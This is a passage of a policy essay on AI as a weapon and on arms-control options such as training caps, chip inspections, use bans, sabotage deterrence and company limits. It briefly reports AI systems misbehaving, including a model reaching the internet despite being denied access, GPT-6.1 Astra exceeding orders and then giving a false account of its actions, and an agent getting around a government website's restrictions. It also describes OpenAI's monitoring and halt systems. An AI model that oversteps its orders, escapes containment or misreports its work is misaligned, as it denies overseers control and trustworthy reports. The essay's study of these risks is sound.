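Officials can also point to experts who disagree. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that in August, days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic insisted its own safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. By September, Anthropic's head of alignment was writing that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Expert opinion moved towards caution within weeks, but officials could still find reassuring statements to quote.

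The benefits of AI are much easier to see than the danger of losing control of it. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had tried to prove for more than 150 years. Commanders can count the targets that AI helped them find. Loss of control of an advanced system has not happened yet, and Hegseth has already told the American armed forces that moving too slowly is the greater risk.

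### Could engineers solve the problem?

If engineers learn to control advanced AI, it will be a good weapon, and the argument that it is too uncontrollable to be a useful one will fail. OpenAI has made some progress. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes a system called Control Room that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. In September, stopping a model took two and a half hours after a person had seen the alert. If Control Room breaks down, work on the most advanced models stops automatically. OpenAI now trains these models without a live internet connection and uses its strongest models to look for weaknesses in the barriers.

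These measures require substantial computing power. In August OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored work used. OpenAI also concedes that it cannot guarantee the barriers will hold against more capable models, according to *OpenAI自曝模型失控险情* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI calls proper safety cases an aspiration and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

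Armies would find such controls harder to use than laboratories do. OpenAI's safest arrangement is to keep a model off the internet and within reach of a halt order, but a hacking system has to enter an enemy's network, and a drone may lose its radio link. An army also can't pause a campaign for 11 days to repair a filter. A system that can be controlled in a laboratory may therefore be much harder to control in war, which somewhat supports the view that AI could be a poor weapon.

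Governments could limit the danger by leaving the gravest decisions to people. Researchers at King's College London found that language models turned to nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated international crises. AI Frontiers argues that the result matters little because no leader would hand that decision to a machine. This is a good reply to the fear that governments will give AI too much authority, but it does little to address the September incident, in which the model reached the internet even though its operators had tried to deny it access.

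### Fear of a rival's system

Even a government that expected its own system to be dangerous might build it if it feared a rival's system more. A calculation with illustrative numbers shows when this happens. Suppose a government gains 10 if it alone has an advanced system and the system stays under control. It loses 30 if only its rival has one, and 100 if any system escapes, whoever built it. If both have systems under control, neither gains. Each system has the same independent chance of escaping. The table gives the government's expected result.

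| Chance that a system escapes | Rival holds back: build | Rival holds back: hold back | Rival builds: build | Rival builds: hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5 | 0 | −9.75 | −33.5 |
| 20% | −12 | 0 | −36 | −44 |
| 40% | −34 | 0 | −64 | −58 |

At 5%, the government does better by building regardless of what its rival does. At 40%, it does better by holding back, whatever its rival does. At 20%, it does better by doing the same as its rival. With these numbers, its best choice depends on its rival's choice from about 9% to 30%. A government in that range may believe that advanced AI is a bad weapon and still build it.

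Grace's suicide race is the extreme case, in which the chance of escape is 100%. Once the rival builds, the government loses 100 whatever it does, so it gains nothing by building too. Most officials who favour racing would see more reason to build, because they would put the chance of escape far lower. They would also count falling behind as a loss of more than 30, since many leaders think that a country that lost the lead in AI could never recover it.

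Restraint is even harder when governments disagree about the danger. If one government thinks the AI has a 5% chance of escaping and its rival thinks the chance is 20%, the first government builds it. The rival then builds one too, because that is now its better choice, so the less cautious government in effect decides for both.

Pausing may set a country back less than governments in an AI race fear, though. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. OpenAI's two pauses lasted a total of about 25 days. If every American company had stopped for that long while Chinese companies carried on, the United States would have lost about an eighth of its lead. A seven-month pause would have erased the lead.

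China's leaders also have reason to fear uncontrollable AI. According to AI Frontiers, they want machines that follow orders from Beijing. A system that ignored its operators would threaten the Communist Party's authority as well as the army's plans. Chinese state television has reported that OpenAI paused after a series of loss-of-control accidents. A Chinese planner could see that report as a reason for caution or as a chance to catch up.

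### What would change planners' minds?

In 1969 Laird, the US defence secretary, wanted to give up his own department's germ weapons, and the science advisers agreed. The equivalent today would be a senior defence official who thought advanced AI was unreliable, backed by independent scientists. Hegseth is pushing in the opposite direction, and no outside campaigner has Laird's authority over the armed forces.

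Evidence that AI systems disobey orders may persuade officers more than warnings about human extinction. GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its orders and then gave a false account of what it had done, which commanders would recognize as a serious fault in a subordinate. A military exercise in which an AI system ignored an order to return, or attacked the wrong side, would probably persuade planners more than any number of incidents in company laboratories.

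Planners also get much of their information from companies that want to sell them models. OpenAI has published awkward details about its failures, but not always quickly. One of its agents got around restrictions on an Australian government website in June, and the authorities heard about it only in September. Employees told Mills that they feared executives would put profit before safety. An official who favoured AI could also leave out a warning about losing control, much as Kissinger left a committee's warning out of his paper for Nixon.

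Germ weapons were also easier to give up because nuclear weapons could do their job. Less capable AI might likewise make uncontrollable AI easier to give up, if people can control it and it is good enough at finding targets, sorting intelligence and defending networks. Planners would need evidence that the extra capability adds little. GPT-6.1 Astra is not encouraging, since its advantage was in doing more work without human help, which armies also want.

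Leaders can also accept limits on a weapon they still value. Finke cites President John F. Kennedy, who reportedly thought the Cuban missile crisis had at least a one in three chance of leading to nuclear war. Finke argues that strong beliefs like this later led governments to accept international inspections they might otherwise have rejected as expensive and intrusive. The nuclear powers still valued their weapons highly. Finke assumes that governments willing to negotiate over AI would see its risks in much the same way, partly because leading AI figures from the United States and China signed a 2023 statement comparing the dangers of AI and nuclear war, though few of the signers were military planners.

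## What could restraint look like for a technology that is useful?

Governments can restrain a technology without giving it up. They can cap its power, forbid particular uses, inspect one another, or threaten any country that races ahead. Companies can also refuse to sell it for some purposes. People have proposed or tried all of these for AI, but governments have so far accepted only the ones that required them to give up little.

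### Caps on computing power

Companies train AI models by running calculations on specialised chips, and more calculations generally produce a more capable model. A treaty could therefore limit AI by capping the number of calculations in any one training run. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips that each do 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second. In 100 days they do about 8.6 × 10²⁶. Under a cap of 10²⁶, the company would have to stop within 12 days or use fewer than 12,000 of its chips for the full 100 days.

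Finke starts from a cap of this kind, with the NATO countries and China as members. It would restrict the training of new models, but members could probably keep using the ones they have. They would therefore give up less than Nixon did in 1969. He destroyed an arsenal, whereas they would keep their current AI and forgo better models.

However, cheating could more easily undermine a cap on AI than a cap on nuclear warheads. A few hidden warheads matter little to a country with hundreds of its own, but one hidden AI model could matter a great deal if it were far better than everyone else's.

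A cap also weakens with time. Finke accepts that it would not pause AI by itself, because developers would keep improving their data and methods. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third of the previous year's level every year, developers would need only 1/243 of the original amount after five years. A cap that ruled out a dangerous model at the start would then allow it, unless the members had kept lowering the limit.

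James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, similarly objects that governments can define missiles by range and payload when they restrict trade in them, but nobody yet understands AI well enough to set a threshold that will last. Countries would also try to set the threshold in their own favor, as China used to do in arms talks by proposing limits that covered American weapons but not its own. Lewis thinks agreements on AI are premature. The Cuban missile crisis gave American and Soviet leaders a common fear, and he sees no equivalent in Beijing or Moscow today.

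Finke focuses mainly on how a cap should end, because governments that expect great benefits from AI will not give them up forever. None of the eight sets of earlier agreements in the survey specifies conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Finke considers several possible conditions, but most could be manipulated. If the cap expired after a period without AI accidents, someone who wanted to keep it could cause an accident. If it expired on a fixed date, companies could spend the last year preparing for a burst of training the day after.

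Finke recommends these terms:

- The agreement lasts five years.
- During that time, a new organisation proposes conditions for raising the cap. They must cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society.
- If the members cannot agree on the conditions, they can extend the cap by two years or let it end.
- A member can leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

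The notice period is based on how quickly a frontier data centre can be built. The fastest builders took around four months, so members who saw an outsider start one could withdraw before it was finished. Four months is shorter than the six required by the treaty on missile defence, but longer than the three required by the Biological Weapons Convention.

A short notice period for withdrawal does less harm than it seems, because the other members could give notice a day after the first. The larger danger is that a member prepares before it leaves. A cap on training does not stop a country from buying chips and building data centres to run existing models. The country could then switch them all to training on the day its notice expired. A treaty on germ weapons faces a similar problem because, as Lewis notes, brewing equipment can also produce germ weapons.

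### What could inspectors see?

The United States could accept a ban on biological weapons without inspections because it expected little harm if other countries cheated. A government that expects AI to decide future wars can't accept limits on AI without inspections, because it would expect cheating to do much more harm.

The largest data centres are easy to find. One can draw a gigawatt, about the output of a big nuclear reactor, and satellites can photograph its construction, power lines and cooling equipment. Even the fastest construction takes months, so a country that looked regularly would probably notice a new site of this size. But photographs show little about what the chips inside are doing, and they are less useful against a country that spreads the work across many small sites. Better methods would make the work easier to spread. The 243-fold saving in the example above would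 shrink a gigawatt job to about four megawatts, which many ordinary data centres could supply.

Governments could also count chips. Only a few companies make the most advanced ones, so a treaty could require them to register each chip at the factory. If every chip also kept a record of its use that its owner could not alter, inspectors could check a sample. Suppose a country declares a million chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them, or 1%, for forbidden work. Inspectors who read the records of 300 chips at random would have a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one of the misused chips. If the country misuses only 1,000 chips, the chance falls to 26%, and inspectors would need to read about 3,000 records to get back to 95%.

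These figures look encouraging, but they apply only to chips that the inspectors know about. Reading more records would not reveal chips that a country smuggled in, made at home without declaring, or bought before the register began. A verification system of this kind would work well against cheating at declared sites, but a careful cheat would use a secret site, where the system would be weak.

Inspectors would also have trouble telling forbidden work from permitted work. Chips training a large model together usually exchange data constantly, while chips answering customers' questions exchange much less. But companies now train models partly by having them attempt huge numbers of problems and rewarding the good answers, and much of that work resembles ordinary use. To be certain, an inspector would have to examine the software, which is what a company or an army most wants to hide.

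Fujimoto and Benz contrast this with the checks on Soviet missiles. The 1987 treaty on land-based missiles banned the SS-20 but not the SS-25, and the two looked identical from outside. Inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from their warheads. Any trained expert could repeat the measurement and get the same answer. There is no comparable instrument for AI. Researchers are learning to trace what happens inside a model, but they cannot yet show that a model is safe in a way that would convince all experts, let alone rival governments.

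Some researchers propose controlling the chips instead. Finke describes proposals under which members would jointly hold digital keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so any member could halt the others by withholding its key. This would deal with violations much faster than an appeal to the UN Security Council, but each government would have to let rivals switch off computers that its own army might be using. Finke assumes that governments will not have such a system, which leaves a damaged reputation as the main penalty for cheating. That penalty is weak for a country that believes it is about to gain a decisive lead.

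### Bans on particular uses

A government can also keep a technology and promise not to use it in a certain way. The best-known example for AI is the November 2024 statement by Biden and Xi that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (Ford, 2026) calls the subject of that statement "low-hanging fruit". Christopher Ford, a former senior American arms control official, thinks this is the decision leaders are least likely to hand to a machine. Both governments therefore gave up almost nothing by making the statement. It is still useful as a first agreement between rivals, but it is poor evidence that they would give up a use of AI they wanted.

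One exception is Perimeter, a system the Soviet Union built, apparently to launch its remaining missiles automatically if sensors detected nuclear strikes and the system lost contact with the general staff. Ford believes Russia still has it. He also sees some logic in letting AI choose targets once an all-out nuclear war has begun, because speed would then matter more than judgment. He doubts that leaders would worry much about the 2024 statement by then.

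The statement does not cover AI that advises people. Ford cites press reports that an operator using Maven, the American targeting system, can approve 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds, compared with 30 an hour without it. Reports about Lavender, an Israeli system, allege that operators under pressure sometimes approved its suggestions automatically. Ford says he can't judge these claims from outside. If they are right, an army could keep a human in charge on paper while the machine in effect made the decision.

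Ford worries more about conventional war between nuclear powers. An AI system that picks the most useful targets might recommend an enemy command post that also controls nuclear missiles. The enemy could take the strike as the start of a nuclear attack and feel pressure to launch before it lost the ability. A ban on AI in nuclear launch would not address this, and a ban on AI in conventional targeting would require armies to give up something they already use.

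Governments have been discussing a ban on one useful technology, autonomous weapons, for over a decade in Geneva. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. Decisions require consensus, so any member can block them. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, 50 states wanted a strict mandate to negotiate before the review conference of November 2026. A group led by Ireland proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027. Russia, the United States and Israel opposed a timetable for binding rules, and the United States largely preferred to let each country control its own weapons under existing law.

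*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal shrank during the week. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty.

- **Early in the week:** a clear majority supports negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028.
- **Thursday evening:** the draft offers "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate".
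- **Friday afternoon:** a new draft would mainly restate existing law and add rules only "where appropriate".
- **About 2:00 on Saturday:** supporters of a treaty offer to negotiate an "instrument" that might not be binding, as long as it includes prohibitions and restrictions.
- **By 3:30:** "negotiate" has become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions have gone.

Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (Associated Press, published by ABC News, 2026) also reports that the members will "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing themselves to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement but conceded that people might take a more pessimistic view.

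In 1995 governments added a ban on blinding lasers to the same convention under the same consensus rule, so that rule cannot be the whole reason for the failure in 2026. Blinding lasers were a narrow type of weapon that armies could easily replace, whereas autonomous weapons are a broad category and are most useful where nothing else works, such as when an enemy has jammed the radio link between a drone and its pilot.

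Defining the weapon is also harder. Ford points out that warships already have guns that can fire at incoming missiles without waiting for a person, and that even an old anti-tank mine has a crude mechanism that determines when it explodes. He thinks the useful question is when, where and within what limits a machine may act alone. Such rules are harder to keep in war than a complete ban, and harder to check, because a change of software could remove a drone's need for a person's approval within hours.

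The majority could write a treaty outside the convention, as supporters of the landmine ban did. Løvold thinks serious governments now have no other choice. Such a treaty could make autonomous weapons less respectable, but the countries building the most of them probably wouldn't join at first.

### Threats against whoever races ahead

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a form of restraint that needs no treaty. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. As Fujimoto and Benz summarise it, if any state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the attempt. They might hack the computers to spoil a training run or, at worst, bomb the data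 centre. Governments that expect this response have little reason to make such a bid.

The idea suits a valuable technology. As a weapon becomes more useful, treaties become harder to keep, but rivals have more reason to stop each other. The idea also doesn't require governments to believe each other's promises.

Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project is only partly comparable to nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate for an attack that everybody would notice. A government planning sabotage would have to act before its rival gained an advantage, so it would have to judge from outside which training run was dangerous. Western intelligence agencies took many years to grasp the scale of the Soviet germ programme, but a training run may take only a few months and look like any other.

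Sabotage might also cause only a delay. If an attack set the United States back four months, the country would still have three months of the seven-month lead over China that Finke estimates. Destroying the chips would cause a longer delay, since replacements take time to make, but copies of a partly trained model could survive elsewhere. The saboteur would have to attack repeatedly, and each attack would make the victim angrier.

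Governments that feared sabotage would also protect their data centres, for example by burying them, scattering them or keeping them secret. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger nuclear programme and hid it. If governments did the same with AI, large data centres would no longer be easy to monitor, so the threat of sabotage could undermine a later treaty.

The most serious objection is the risk of escalation. A data centre that trains models may also serve banks, hospitals or military headquarters, and an attack on it could look like the start of a war. Ford observes that deterrence always involves creating some danger, and that without any risk of escalation there is almost no deterrence. A threat mild enough to be safe would not stop a country that expected AI to give it lasting dominance, and one strong enough to do so could start the kind of war that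 deterrence is supposed to prevent.

Even so, governments may behave this way whether or not anyone adopts the idea as a policy. A state that believes a rival is months from permanent superiority has an obvious motive for sabotage. Agreed limits and inspections would give it another way to reassure itself.

### When companies set limits

Private companies own the most capable AI models, so they can refuse to allow some uses that their government wants. Companies had no such power over germ weapons, because the government ran that programme itself. OpenAI has also paused its own training for safety reasons, though only briefly.

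The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested how far a company can restrict military use of its technology. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic then asked for assurances that the armed forces would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. When negotiations failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricted the use of Claude by the armed forces and by contractors on Pentagon work.

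Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal powers. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco ruled one of the designations unlawful and called the government's action retaliation, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had enough grounds to consider continued use of Claude a national security risk. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering a further appeal.

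The company asked for a limit on autonomous weapons similar to the one most governments wanted in Geneva. Its refusal left the Pentagon without a leading model, but the Pentagon could buy from other companies, and no rule required them to insist on the same conditions. The restraint applied only to one supplier's product, so the government was still free to build the weapons. The penalty may also discourage other suppliers from setting similar limits.

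Competition also makes it hard for companies to slow down alone. Finke notes that at the 2026 World Economic Forum, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said they favoured slower development but doubted that governments could reach an agreement.

The White House has encouraged companies to regulate themselves. On 29 September it signed a voluntary accord with six AI companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". An accord like this can make companies more careful, but it doesn't limit what the government itself does with AI.

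### Restraint or a monopoly on code-breaking?

In private, the American government has been less relaxed. According to the New York Times, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, asked OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026 to pause their research on cryptography. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it. As of 4 December, neither the agency nor the companies had publicly confirmed or denied the request.

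*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that their models were progressing unexpectedly fast on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. That would be of great military value, because a country that could do it could read messages its enemies believed were secret. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

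Anthropic and OpenAI responded on 5 December with a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They confirmed that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and said that these posed no immediate threat. They had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. VandeHei says it is unclear whether all the companies paused.

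Nixon's renunciation ended his own government's programme, whereas the NSA asked private companies to stop and wanted the remaining research to continue under its oversight. The request was secret, and no rival took part. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, stressed "ensuring America's leadership" in the technology.

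Yet on 2 December the NSA publicly urged organisations to move faster to newer encryption standards, which the weaknesses do not affect. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems by the first half of 2027. A state that wanted only to keep its advantage would not have given this advice, because the discoveries will be much less useful to American code-breakers once enemies have also switched, though the agency could still use them on messages it had already intercepted. The United States depends on encryption more than almost any other country, so it has much to lose if others learn the same methods.

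The US government was probably trying to stop a dangerous capability from spreading while keeping its own access to it. The existing nuclear powers took a similar position when they asked everyone else to promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. This kind of restraint can make the world safer, but it does little to persuade a rival to hold back. A Chinese official who read about the US request could reasonably conclude that the capability was worth having and that the Americans meant to keep it.

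The episode also shows that the US government can restrain frontier AI companies when it wants to. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and he compares the NSA's role to a secret regulatory regime. The government has used this power where it saw a threat to national security, but it has shown no sign of accepting the same limits on itself.

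### The price of each form

The forms of restraint differ greatly in what they would cost a government that values AI.

| Form | What the state gives up | What it keeps | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training | Models above the limit | Its existing models | Proposal |
| Human control of nuclear launch | An option that few leaders want | Every other military use | US–China statement, 2024 |
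| Ban on autonomous weapons | Weapons that attack without human control | AI that advises people | Talks continue until 2028 |
| Inspection of chips and data centres | Secrecy about its computing and perhaps its models | The technology, within agreed limits | Proposal |
| Threat of sabotage | The chance of an unchallenged lead, and the safety of its data centres | Freedom to develop AI until a rival feels threatened | Proposal |
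| Limits set by companies | One supplier's model for certain uses | Models from other suppliers | Anthropic's dispute in the courts |
| Confining research to a trusted team | Very little | Access to the results | NSA request, with no announced pause |

Existing international agreements commit their signatories to the least. Two examples are the Biden–Xi statement and the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026. The United States and China did not sign the Paris Call. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

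Sharing warnings may still be a sensible place to start. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that the time for AI arms control may not have come, because governments are still working out what they want from the technology. In the meantime they recommend confidence-building measures, a Cold War tool in which rivals exchange information to reduce the risk of misunderstanding. Governments give up a little secrecy but no weapons. If officials learned from those exchanges that their rivals had also had trouble controlling advanced models, some might doubt how much an unrestricted system was worth.

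On 23 November, UN secretary-general António Guterres called on governments to develop a global framework for managing AI's risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He had earlier set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on autonomous weapons, but two days before his appeal the conference in Geneva declined to use the word "negotiate". He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to hold governments to the one-year deadline.
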